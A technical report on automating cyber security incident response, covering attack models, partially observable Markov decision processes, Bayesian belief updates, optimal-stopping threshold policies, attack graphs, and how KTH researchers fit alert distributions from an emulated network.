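# Automated security response with and without a known attack model

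## Security response as a decision made from incomplete evidence

Security response is the set of actions an organisation takes against a suspected or confirmed intrusion into its computer systems. Responders may block traffic at the edge of the network, cut an infected machine off from other machines, revoke a stolen password or rebuild a server from a clean backup. Detection, a separate job, supplies the evidence that something may be wrong, and response begins from that evidence. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, likewise separates Detect from Respond and Recover. It divides the work after detection into containment (stopping the incident from spreading), eradication (deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, fixing the flaws the attacker used)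 and restoration of normal service.

Researchers have tried for more than two decades to automate some of these decisions. An automated defender has only alerts and logs as evidence, and it needs a policy (many papers say "strategy"), which is a rule that maps its observations so far to its next action. A designer can compute the policy from an attack model, which describes what the attacker can do and how it behaves, or let a program learn the policy from measurements without being given such a model. The two methods overlap because many of the measurements come from simulators in which somebody has already programmed an attacker.

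### Staff, playbooks and fixed rules

In most organisations, people in a security operations centre (SOC) still decide how to respond to an attack. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs from across the network and raises alerts for them. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024), a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm, describes two such responses. Shutting down compromised systems was key to stopping the WannaCry attack in 2017, and responders divided the network into new, separate segments after the 2014 attack on Sony. Measures like these can interrupt normal work, so the operator has to weigh the interruption against the harm the attacker may be doing.

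Human response is also slow. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) cites an average of 73 days to respond to an incident and recover from it. In a ransomware attack, a delay of a few minutes may be enough for the malware to encrypt systems or spread. The number of alerts adds to the delay. According to the SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. The figure is best taken as an indication of scale, because a vendor sponsored the paper and few teams would want to spend the same time on every alert.

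Responders usually work from a playbook, a written list of steps for one type of incident. Platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) carry out some of these steps automatically, such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a credential when a specified event occurs. In its simplest form, an automated playbook is already a policy, a table that maps alert patterns to actions. Anyone can read it, and it makes responses predictable, which matters to an organisation that has to account for them. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, notes that standard procedures can also keep an analyst from acting beyond them.

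Fixed rules are expensive to maintain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that neither kind of platform is a "set and forget" tool, and advises organisations that run their own to expect to need several full-time staff for configuration and maintenance. Engineers have to retune the rules whenever the network, the software or the threats change. If they fall behind, the platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack, isolate the machine and disrupt the service it was meant to protect. Playbooks are also unwieldy. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that many are more than 40 pages long, and that much of their content is general advice with no direct bearing on the response. In a survey of security teams, the SANS Institute found that cost and engineering effort were the biggest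 obstacles to automation. Teams had succeeded most with well-understood processes such as phishing response, and planned to automate breach response later.

New attacks are a harder problem than upkeep. A rule detects a pattern that somebody anticipated, so an unfamiliar attack matches no rule or the wrong one. Some intruders avoid malware and use the administrative tools already on the machine, and a rule broad enough to catch them will also flag the administrators. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to write detailed procedures for every situation and recommend writing them for the most common incidents. They suggest automatic containment in some cases, but want incident handlers to still be able to choose actions manually. Newer tools have not changed this arrangement much so far. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, found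 that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### The decision loop in one small network

Take a network with a public gateway, a web server behind it and a database server behind the web server. Customers come in through the gateway, and so would an attacker. At any minute the network is in one of three states: clean, web server compromised, or both servers compromised. The defender cannot observe the state. What it receives each minute is a count of alerts from an intrusion detection system, software that watches traffic for suspicious patterns. It then picks one of four actions:

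- wait
- block the gateway
- isolate the web server
- restore the web server from a clean copy

The state may change, a new count arrives, and the defender chooses again.

Alert counts are evidence of an attack but not proof. On his test network at KTH, Hammar recorded many false alerts in normal operation, but the distribution of counts was clearly different during an attack. Counts also rose and fell with the number of ordinary customers, so forty alerts in a minute could mean either an intruder or heavy customer traffic. Designers of training simulators sometimes accidentally remove this ambiguity by giving the defender information that no real monitoring tool could reliably produce, such as a flag that reads "this host is compromised". *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, calls these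 "magic" observations.

If the defender acts too late, the attacker reaches the database, and if it acts needlessly, customers lose the service. A reward makes these errors comparable by assigning a number to each combination of state and action. In a typical scoring, from Hicks and colleagues, the defender receives −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for not intervening.

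The defender can use these numbers to decide when to restore the web server. Let *p* be the probability that the server is compromised, and suppose that a compromise, if ignored, lasts *n* minutes. Leaving the server alone earns 0.1*n* − 2*pn* on average. Restoring it at once earns −1 + 0.1(*n* − 1), if the repair works immediately and the attacker does not come back. Restoring is therefore better when *p* is greater than 0.55/*n*. If a compromise would last one minute, the defender should be more than 55% sure before it acts, but if it would last ten minutes, 5.5% is enough. The right action therefore depends on what the attacker would do next as well as on what it has done. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting one more minute and looking at the next alert count before deciding, which is what makes the problem difficult.

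The choice of reward values matters as much as the calculation. A flat penalty of −2 makes losing the database no worse than losing the web server, and Hicks and colleagues warn against accidentally equating such different outcomes. A program trained with this mistake will learn to collect a high reward while defending the network badly.

### Partial observation and belief

The standard mathematical form of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

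- a set of states *s*, a set of defender actions *a* and a set of observations *o* (the alert counts)
- a transition function *f*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the next state is *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*
- an observation function *z*(*o* | *s*), the probability of each alert count in each state
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight
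- a probability distribution over the starting state

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected value of the discounted sum *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Since the state is hidden, the policy has to work from the history of alerts and actions, which grows every minute. The belief replaces this history with a fixed-size summary, the defender's probability distribution over the hidden states given all that it has seen and done. In the small network the belief is three numbers that add up to one, say 0.7 for clean, 0.2 for a compromised web server and 0.1 for both. In a POMDP the defender loses nothing by keeping only the belief, so a policy can be a rule such as "restore when the probability of a compromised web server exceeds some threshold". The defender needs both *f* and *z*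 to update the belief by Bayes' rule after each new count, so a defender that reports "a 30% chance of intrusion" in this sense has relied on some account of how attackers move and what alerts they cause.

### The four parts of an attack model

The attacker does not appear in the list above. Hammar points out that a POMDP assumes an attacker with a fixed policy and hides that policy inside *f*. Hicks and colleagues describe the same arrangement from the learner's side, where the environment is everything except the defender, with the adversary included. To see what is inside, write *u* for the attacker's action and π<sub>A</sub>(*u* | *s*) for the probability that the attacker chooses it in state *s*. Then

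*f*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> π<sub>A</sub>(*u* | *s*) · *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *u*)

where *p* is the probability of each outcome once both sides have acted. The formula, together with *z*, divides an attack model into four parts.

| Part | In the small network | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Scan the gateway, exploit the web server, break into the database, do nothing | The set over which the sum runs |
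| Policy | How often the attacker tries each action in each state | π<sub>A</sub>(*u* \| *s*) |
| Success probabilities | How often an attempt on the database works | *p*(*s*′ \| *s*, *a*, *u*) |
| Alerts caused | The spread of alert counts while the attacker is active | *z*(*o* \| *s*) |

The literature uses the term "attack model" more loosely than this report does. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) defines an attack model at one point by the vulnerabilities an attacker would exploit, and at another by the attacker's objective, available attacks and knowledge. This report places objective and knowledge under policy because both affect the attacker's choices.

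It is useful to keep the parts separate because different attackers can produce the same *f*. Suppose a skilled intruder on the web server tries the database in three minutes out of ten and succeeds half the time. The chance of losing the database is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per minute. A clumsier intruder who tries every minute and succeeds 15% of the time gives the same figure. If the defender then limits login attempts to one every five minutes, the risk falls to 0.10 at best against the skilled intruder and to 0.03 against the clumsy one. The defender could not have predicted this difference from records of past compromises alone, but might have predicted it from alert counts, since the clumsy intruder makes more than three times as many attempts.

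Designers vary in how much of this they know in advance. At one end, all four parts are known, and a planner can compute a policy without any data from the network. The CAGE-2 benchmark, which simulates a persistent attacker in a company network, comes close to this because its code completely determines the attacker's behavior. It is also narrow, with around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures by Hammar and colleagues' count.

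Hammar's thesis falls in the middle of the range. He specifies the attacker's actions by hand, runs them on an emulated copy of the network (real software in virtual containers) and estimates the alert distributions from the resulting logs. He often assumes a worst-case policy for the attacker, who wants the opposite of what the defender wants and can see everything, including the defender's alerts. He argues that the defender does not know the attacker's goal or what information it has, and he cites the 2017 NotPetya attack as one that aimed at maximal harm. But a worst case is still an assumption about behaviour, and a policy built on it may interrupt service more often than is necessary against a milder attacker.

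In the most extreme case, the designer supplies no model, and the learner receives only a record of what it observed, what it did and the losses that resulted. Huang and colleagues see this as the main attraction of learning for security, since the system is too complex to describe and the defender does not know how the attacker behaves.

### Two meanings of "model-based"

The term "model-based" has different meanings in security and reinforcement learning. In security work, a model-based response usually means a policy computed from an attack model that somebody supplied in advance. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the model describes the environment's dynamics and costs, and the program commonly estimates it from its own data. Huang and colleagues use the term in the reinforcement learning sense. Their model-based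 learner estimates the transition probabilities and the cost function and then plans with them, while their model-free learner skips the estimate and searches directly for actions that turn out well.

*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) is model-based in the reinforcement-learning sense but data-driven in the security sense, because it is not given an attack model. It learns a model of the dynamics, called a world model, and trains on sequences that the world model generates. This reduces the number of interactions with the running network, where the millions that model-free methods need would be impractical. *CyberWorld* (2026) takes the same approach and gives another reason for it. If a learner predicts the dynamics separately from choosing actions, it could in principle keep what it has learned about the network when the attacker's policy changes. The formula above separates the network from the attacker's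 policy as *p* and π<sub>A</sub>, but a world model has to learn this separation from data.

The opposite confusion, that a model-free learner depends on no attack model, does more damage. Such a learner updates its policy without an explicit model, but few organisations would let it learn from its mistakes on the network they depend on, so it usually trains in a simulator. Hicks and colleagues observe that most simulators so far use attackers with fixed policies. The programmer of such a simulator chooses all four parts of an attack model, namely the list of attacks, the order in which the attacker tries them, their odds of success and the alerts that follow. The learner never reads this code, but it fits its policy to what the code produces. Hicks and colleagues write that reinforcement-learning agents "do not rely on prior human knowledge or understanding". That fairly describes the learning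 rule, but it is hard to reconcile with their warning that simplistic or predictable simulated attackers lead to brittle defences with little success outside the simulator. World models trained on simulator data are exposed to the same problem, because they learn a copy of a hand-written attacker.

### Three research traditions

Hammar sorts research on automated response into control theory, reinforcement learning and game theory, and assigns one main limitation to each. These judgments are broad because he uses them to identify the gap his thesis aims to fill.

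Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. It can model a computer network as a system that moves from state to state in discrete time steps. It then typically finds the best policy by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Hammar objects that this approach scales poorly. If each server is either clean or compromised, 30 servers already have more than a billion joint states. Some problems have a special structure that allows a shortcut, but a designer cannot assume that a given problem will have one.

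Reinforcement learning handles large problems better because a neural network can replace the enormous table of states. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small, limited steps, is a common choice. According to Hammar, however, deep reinforcement learning for security response has no proof of optimality, and training often fails to converge when the attacker adapts to the defence. Hicks and colleagues think that turning a real defence problem into states, actions and rewards is the harder task, and that the algorithms are not the main bottleneck. The two views are compatible, but they call for different remedies, because a better algorithm would not fix a badly chosen reward.

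Game theory treats the attacker as a second player instead of assuming fixed behaviour. Attacker and defender each choose a policy with the other in mind, and the goal is to find an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. This suits an opponent who studies the defence and works around it. Hammar's criticism is that researchers have tested nearly all of these methods only by analysis or in simulation, so their performance on operational systems remains unproven. A year later, Hammar and colleagues argued that all three traditions need a simulator that captures how the system reacts to attacks and countermeasures, and that such simulators are rarely available in practice.

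## Computing a policy from a known attack model

A designer who knows all four parts of an attack model still needs one rule for turning alerts into a belief and another for turning that belief into an action.

### Updating the belief

Suppose the defender holds the belief *b*, takes action *a* and then receives the alert count *o*. Bayes' rule gives its new belief in each state *s*′:

*b*′(*s*′) = *C* · *z*(*o* | *s*′) · Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *b*(*s*) · π<sub>A</sub>(*u* | *s*) · *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *u*)

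The double sum gives the predicted probability that the network is now in *s*′, added up over every state it may have been in and every action the attacker may have taken there. The factor *z* then weights this prediction by how likely the new count is in *s*′, and *C* rescales the results so that they sum to one.

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) writes the update in this form, with the attacker's policy π<sub>A</sub> as an explicit term. Without that term, or a transition function *f* that already contains it, the defender cannot compute an exact belief, however good its alerts are. The assumed attacker policy can be very simple. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) assumes that an intrusion starts with probability 0.01 in each 30-second step and then follows a fixed list of actions. An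 intrusion therefore starts after 50 minutes on average, a rate that is convenient for an experiment but far too high for most companies.

A small example shows how much such numbers matter. There are two states, attack and no attack. An attack starts with probability 0.1 per step and continues until the defender acts. A high alert count has probability 0.1 without an attack and 0.6 with one, and the defender acts when its belief in an attack reaches 0.5. Before it reads the next count, its predicted probability of an attack is *q* = *b* + 0.1(1 − *b*). After a high count the belief becomes

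*b*′ = 0.6*q* / (0.6*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*))

Starting from a belief of 0, the defender predicts 0.10, and the first high count raises the belief to 0.06/0.15 = 0.40. The next prediction is 0.46, and a second high count raises the belief to 0.276/0.330 = 0.84, so the defender acts at the second count. Given the same alerts, a defender that assumes a start probability of 0.01 acts one step later.

| What the defender assumes | Belief after one high count | After two | After three |
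|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0.1, high count during attack 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 | (already acted) |
| Start 0.01, high count during attack 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Start 0.1, high count during attack 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The last row shows a defender that expects a stealthy attacker, who causes a high count in only 20% of steps. High counts are then weaker evidence of an attack, so the defender needs three in a row before it responds.

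Now suppose that the attacker is stealthy but the defender still assumes that an attack causes high counts with probability 0.6, so its rule is unchanged. The defender acts on the second high count, or on the first if at least two low counts came before it. For an attack that is under way from the first step and causes high counts with probability *h*, this takes 2 − *h* + 1/*h* steps on average. That is 3.1 steps against the attacker the defender expects and 6.8 against the stealthy one. With no attack, *h* is 0.1 and a false alarm comes after 11.9 steps on average, which is less than twice as long as the defender takes to respond to the stealthy attacker.

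Low counts mislead it even more. After ten in a row, its belief is 0.09. The correct belief is 0.48, because low counts reveal little when the attacker seldom sets off an alert. Such an attacker is easy to produce. For their 2022 paper, Hammar and Stadler ran three scripted attackers on an emulated network. The novice, who guessed passwords by brute force and scanned ports, clearly changed the alert counts. The alert distributions for the experienced and expert attackers mostly overlapped with those from normal operation.

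### From belief to action

The example took the threshold of 0.5 as given. To compute it, the defender has to compare acting now with waiting for more evidence, and the Bellman equation makes that comparison for every belief:

*V*(*b*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *b*(*s*) · *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*o*</sub> P(*o* | *b*, *a*) · *V*(*b*′) ]

Here *V*(*b*) is the highest expected reward the defender can get from belief *b* onwards. The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the states. The second sum averages the future value over the possible next alert counts, each of which leads to an updated belief *b*′. The optimal policy takes the action that achieves the maximum.

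*V* appears on both sides, so the equation does not give the answer directly. Dynamic programming solves it by working backwards from the final step, where the best action depends only on the immediate reward. The program uses the value of every belief at that step to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If there is no final step, the program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

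Two steps are enough to see the effect. Keep the probabilities of the example and ignore discounting. Let a needless action cost 1, an attack left in place at the end cost 1, and each step of waiting during an attack cost 0.1. At the final step, acting costs 1 − *b* on average and doing nothing costs *b*, so the defender should act when its belief exceeds 0.5. One step earlier it can also wait for another count. At a belief of 0.40, acting at once costs 0.60. Waiting costs 0.04 for the delay. A high count then follows with probability 0.33 and raises the belief to 0.836, at which point the defender acts. A low count follows with probability 0.67, lowers the belief to 0.275, and the defender leaves the system alone. The total is

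0.04 + 0.33 × 0.164 + 0.67 × 0.275 = 0.28

so waiting is much better. The same comparison at other beliefs puts the threshold for acting at 0.64. It is higher than at the final step because the defender still has another count to come, and that information is worth something.

A program cannot compute the value function one belief at a time, because there are infinitely many beliefs. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) explains that when the horizon and the sets of actions and observations are finite, the value function consists of linear pieces, each belonging to one plan for the remaining steps. A program can store these pieces instead of the beliefs. In the example, the cost at the final step has two pieces, *b* and 1 − *b*, which meet at 0.5. For a problem with two states, Krishnamurthy also recommends the cruder exercise of running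 the recursion on a grid of beliefs between 0 and 1. The tutorial's own example is a worn machine that an operator can keep or replace, judging its condition from the quality of what it makes. Restoring a server that may be compromised has much the same structure.

### Optimal stopping and the threshold theorem

In many response problems, the defender chooses only when to act. Mathematicians call these optimal stopping problems. In Hammar and Stadler's 2022 model, the defender can take three measures, called "stops", in a fixed order. It revokes user certificates, then blacklists the addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged, then blocks the gateway for everybody. The 2023 model has seven stops, including four that drop traffic by the priority of the alerts it causes.

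For such problems, Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy has a simple form. Let *l* be the number of stops the defender has left, out of *L*. Then there are thresholds

α<sub>1</sub> ≥ α<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ α<sub>*L*</sub>

and an optimal policy that takes the next measure exactly when the belief in an intrusion reaches α<sub>*l*</sub>. The last remaining measure, which cuts off all customers, has the highest threshold. The 2022 theorem covers an attacker with a fixed start probability. The 2023 theorem covers a best response to any given attacker policy, where a best response is the policy that does best against that one opponent. The form of the policy stays the same across attackers, but the values of the thresholds do not.

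With more than one stop, the theorem has a condition on the alert distributions, total positivity of order 2, or TP-2. For two states, it requires that for any two counts *o* < *o*′,

*z*(*o* | no attack) · *z*(*o*′ | attack) ≥ *z*(*o*′ | no attack) · *z*(*o* | attack)

TP-2 requires that the ratio of a count's probability under attack to its probability without an attack never fall as the count rises. The worked example meets this condition because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 is greater than 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Krishnamurthy shows that a larger observation always leads to a larger belief if and only if TP-2 holds. Poisson counts, binomial counts and normal distributions of equal spread all satisfy it when their averages rise with the state.

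TP-2 can fail on an ordinary network, although Hammar and Stadler describe their assumptions as generally met in practice. Suppose a company runs its own vulnerability scan every few hours, which sets off a flood of alerts. Alert counts are low, medium or high with probabilities 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 without an attack, and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 with one. A medium count is then ten times as likely under attack as without one, but a high count is only 1.3 times as likely, because high counts usually come from the scan. In the 2022 paper, Hammar and Stadler give stochastic monotonicity as an example of a sufficient condition, but in the usual sense of the term it is too weak to guarantee TP-2. It holds in this example, since an attack makes both "at least medium" and "high" counts more likely, yet TP-2 fails.

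With two states the failure does little harm. The belief does not depend on how the designer labels the counts, so sorting them by the ratio instead of by size restores the condition. With three or more states, one ordering of the counts has to suit every pair of states, and such an ordering may not exist. Beliefs also become harder to rank. In the small network, one belief might be 0.5 clean, 0.1 web server compromised and 0.4 both compromised, and another 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The first gives a greater chance that the database is lost and also a greater chance that nothing is wrong. *Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs* (2017), which applies the theory to advertising in social media, shows that under suitable conditions the single threshold becomes a curve through the space of beliefs, with stopping on one side and continuing on the other.

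TP-2 does not require the alerts to be informative. Two identical distributions satisfy it, and the defender can then rely only on elapsed time. In the worked example, the belief after *k* steps would be 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, which passes 0.5 at the seventh step. Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, study this situation for uses such as machine maintenance. Their controller sees the state of the system only when it restarts it. They prove that if the expected running cost never falls while the controller waits, an optimal policy restarts after a set time that depends on the last state the controller saw. Under an additional ordering assumption, the wait is never longer after a worse state. For security, this means rebuilding servers on a schedule, which is a reasonable defence against an intruder whom the alerts do not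 reveal.

The threshold theorem is useful in practice because it shrinks the search for a policy. If beliefs between 0 and 1 are represented by 100 grid points, and a policy assigns "act" or "wait" to each, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible policies, about 10<sup>30</sup>, but only 101 of them have a single threshold. A defender with seven stops needs to find only seven thresholds, one for each stop.

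In 2022, Hammar and Stadler judged their problem too large for dynamic programming. Their model has only two states besides the end state, but each observation combines counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. Their algorithm instead adjusts the policy's thresholds by trial. It moves every threshold slightly up or down at random, simulates one episode with these changes and one with the opposite changes, and then shifts the thresholds towards whichever did better. This finds only a local optimum, so they ran it several times from different starting points.

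### Attack graphs

With a two-state model, a defender can work out when to act but not where. Choosing where to act requires a state that describes how far the attacker has got. An attack graph describes this with one node for each capability the attacker may gain, such as a login on the web server, and one edge for each exploit that leads from one capability to another. Security analysts already used such graphs offline to decide which flaws to patch first. *Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2015) turned an attack graph into a POMDP, so that the defender could respond while an attack was in progress.

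Their example has 20 nodes. Nine are entry points, and two are critical assets. The attack spreads like an infection:

- Each entry point becomes enabled with a known probability per step.
- An AND node needs all of its predecessors. If it has two, and the exploits from them have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, it becomes enabled with probability 0.2 per step.
- An OR node needs at least one predecessor.
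- Each enabled node reveals itself to the defender with its own detection probability.

The defender responds by temporarily disabling services such as SSH (remote login) or FTP (file transfer), which removes the attacker's capabilities that depend on them. Since the defender can disable any combination, six services give 64 possible actions. The cost function penalizes both the capabilities the attacker holds and the services that users lose.

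This attack model describes the network in detail but includes little detail about the attacker. Each edge gives the probability that the attacker discovers or uses the exploit, which combines the attacker's choice with its chance of success. Miehling and colleagues also assume that false positives never occur, so one alert at a node proves that the attacker is there. This makes the belief update far easier than on Hammar's test network, which has many false alerts. Their later work drops this assumption and treats false alarms as an unavoidable part of the evidence.

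At the other extreme, the defender receives no alerts. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses attack graphs of a computer network and two industrial robots, and assumes an attacker so quiet that the defender never updates its belief about the attacker's position. The defender treats the attacker as equally likely to be at any node except the target, so in a graph with 20 nodes and one target, each of the other nodes has a probability of 1/19. This uniform distribution is itself a strong assumption about the attacker, because it makes a machine deep inside the network as likely a position as the public gateway.

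### Why exact solution does not scale

A graph with 20 nodes, each enabled or not, has 2<sup>20</sup> states, just over a million. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state. The standard update multiplies this list by a table with a row and a column for each state. Unless the table has structure that shortens the calculation, this takes about 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications for every new set of alerts.

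Finding the policy is harder still. If the value function has *n* pieces at one step, it has *U* × *n*<sup>*Y*</sup> candidate pieces one step earlier, where *U* is the number of actions and *Y* is the number of possible observations. With four actions and alert counts that are either high or low, one piece becomes 4, then 64, then 16,384, and then more than a billion at the fourth step. If the defender distinguishes ten alert levels instead of two, the second step produces over four million. A program can delete any piece that is never the best, but in the worst case it can delete none.

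Better programming is unlikely to remove the problem. Krishnamurthy notes that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any of them. But this result concerns the worst case, and a real network may have structure that makes its problem easier.

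Attack graphs have some of this structure. An attacker can gain a capability only after gaining the ones it depends on, so Miehling and colleagues keep only the states that are consistent with this order. In a simple chain of 20 nodes, this reduces the number of states from more than a million to 21. The reduction is much smaller in a graph with many independent branches. For the belief update, Krishnamurthy provides simpler transition tables that provably give upper and lower bounds on the exact belief with a fraction of the computation.

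For larger networks, the defender in Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2019), *Control-Theoretic Approaches to Cyber-Security*, plans only from its current belief instead of computing a complete policy in advance. It uses a form of tree search, sampling possible attack paths from the model and comparing how bad the outcomes would be under different actions. This scales much better, but the program must keep computing during the attack, and a good response may be useless if it comes too late.

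### What the designer has to know

The main attraction of this approach is that it can come with a proof that, if the model is correct and the solution exact, no other policy has a higher expected reward. It also needs little or no training data; a few probabilities and costs defined the whole worked example. A threshold policy is easier to read than the weights of a neural network, so an operator can more easily object to a rule such as "block the gateway when the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.9".

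A policy computed this way depends on the numbers in the model. Engineers can estimate alert distributions from logs, but measuring the attacker's behaviour is much harder. Miehling and colleagues point out that in other fields, a designer learns the probabilities from earlier runs of the same problem. Cyber attacks are targeted and rarely repeat, so there is little useful data. The method also assumes that the attacker's habits stay the same, which is hard to justify when the attacker can change them at will. Hammar and Stadler's 2022 model even fixes in advance how many measures it takes to stop the intruder: one for a novice, two for an experienced attacker and three for an expert.

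Miehling and colleagues reply that a model can be useful without accurate probabilities. Sampling can reveal bottlenecks in the attack graph, places that most routes to the target pass through, and these depend mainly on how the network is connected. This is a good argument for using the model to decide where to defend, but it is less convincing for deciding when, since changing a start probability was enough to delay the response in the worked example.

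A designer who does not trust the probabilities can leave them out. The defender then tracks only which states are possible and how much harm each could have involved so far, and it chooses the action with the least bad worst case. Miehling and colleagues find that this approach covers a much wider range of attackers, including ones that change their behaviour. But the computation is harder because there are no distributions to sample from. An attacker could also exploit the policy's caution by deliberately setting off alerts until the defender shuts down its own services. Miehling and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the defender considers a range of probability distributions and prepares for the least favourable one. A narrower range makes the defender less pessimistic, but the designer has to know more about the attacker to justify it.

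## Estimating the model from logs and alerts

Alerts are the easiest part of an attack model to measure, but a company's own logs are a poor place to measure them because they seldom record when an intruder was present. The research group at KTH uses a copy of the network instead. The researchers launch the attacks themselves, so they know when each one began. Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, describes the method in seven steps:

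1. Specify the target network, with its machines, services and connections.
2. Build an emulated copy of it.
3. Run attacks and ordinary client traffic on the copy, and record the logs and alerts.
4. Fit a model, such as a POMDP, to the recordings.
5. Learn a policy by simulating the model.
6. Test the policy on the emulated copy.
7. Deploy the policy if it does well. If not, collect more data and learn again.

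### The copy and the staged attacks

Hammar calls the copy a digital twin, an engineering term for a virtual replica with the same software and configuration as the original. Each machine is a Docker container, a lightweight package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. In both their 2022 and 2023 studies, Hammar and Stadler emulated 31 devices on one large server. They also imitated connection speeds and the occasional loss of data packets on the way to the public internet. Several machines have deliberate weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords or old software with known flaws.

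The clients are programs too, and in the 2023 study an average of 20 new ones arrive in each 30-second step and request randomly chosen services. The study includes them because ordinary requests set off false alerts, and the defender has to learn what those look like.

The 2022 study uses the novice, experienced and expert scripts as attackers, each with a fixed list of steps. The 2023 attacker picks at random from 25 commands: eight scans, nine password-guessing attacks and eight exploits. Seven of the exploits use specific flaws with catalogue numbers from 2010 to 2017, so the staged attacks are well known and none are recent.

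The twin supplies the measurements, but the defender learns in a simulator because learning directly on the twin, though possible in principle, would be far too slow. According to Hammar, one attack or reconfiguration can take several minutes on the twin but only milliseconds in a simulator. The 2022 study used 10,000 training episodes per run. Even if each episode lasted only 50 minutes, the average time before an intrusion starts, one run would take almost a year on the twin.

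### From log entries to alert distributions

Hammar illustrates the measurement with an attacker who guesses SSH passwords. The server logs each failed attempt, and Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, raises alerts when traffic matches its rules. At the end of the interval, a program counts the alerts and login attempts, for example one severe alert, nine warnings and four login attempts. The defender receives only the numbers (1, 9, 4) and updates its belief from them.

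The 2022 study uses these three counters. The 2023 study uses a single number, the total of Snort's alerts weighted by priority. To choose it, Hammar and Stadler compared hundreds of metrics by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

*D* = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *z*(*o* | no attack) · log[ *z*(*o* | no attack) / *z*(*o* | attack) ]

A metric with *D* = 0 gives no information about whether an attack is under way. Snort's alerts had the largest divergence, but this ranking depends on which attacks were staged. In the worked example of the previous section, high counts have probability 0.1 without an attack, and *D* is 0.55 for the attacker who causes them in 60% of steps. For the stealthy attacker, who causes them in 20% of steps, *D* is 0.04. Another metric might have been a better choice against such an attacker.

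Hammar and Stadler recorded 23,000 steps, about eight days of operation. They then fitted one distribution to the steps without an intrusion and another to the steps with one. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

*z*(*o* | *s*) ≈ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · N(*o*; μ<sub>*k*</sub>, σ<sub>*k*</sub>²)

Here *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of curve *k*, and μ<sub>*k*</sub> and σ<sub>*k*</sub> are its mean and standard deviation. If the program knew which curve had produced each count, it could simply compute averages. Since it does not, it uses expectation-maximisation, which starts from a rough guess and alternates between two calculations:

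- **Expectation:** for each count, compute the probability that each curve produced it.
- **Maximisation:** recompute the weight, mean and spread of each curve, using these probabilities to share out the counts.

Suppose the current guess has two equally weighted curves, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 100, the other with mean 600 and standard deviation 200. A count of 300 belongs to the first with probability 0.45 and to the second with probability 0.55, and it contributes to both averages in that proportion. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the program may settle on a solution that is only locally the best. The experimenters have already labelled which steps were attacks, so the algorithm does not have to work that out.

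The fitted model is a mixture of two curves for normal operation and a mixture of three for intrusions. Both mixtures have most of their probability at counts below 1,000, but the intrusion mixture also has a good deal at higher counts. Hammar and Stadler then checked whether the fitted distributions satisfy TP-2, the condition behind the threshold theorem. They tested its inequality about 72 million times, and it held in almost every case.

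The theorem strictly requires this condition to hold in every case, and bell curves of different widths can easily violate it. Suppose the count has mean 200 and standard deviation 100 without an attack, and mean 500 and standard deviation 300 with one. The wider curve has more probability at both extremes, so the ratio of attack to no attack is 0.61 at a count of zero but only 0.19 at a count of 162. A defender using this model would treat a count of zero as weaker evidence against an attack than an ordinary count of 162. Such exceptions may do little harm if they are rare, but they come from the shape of the fitted curves and may not reflect how the network behaves.

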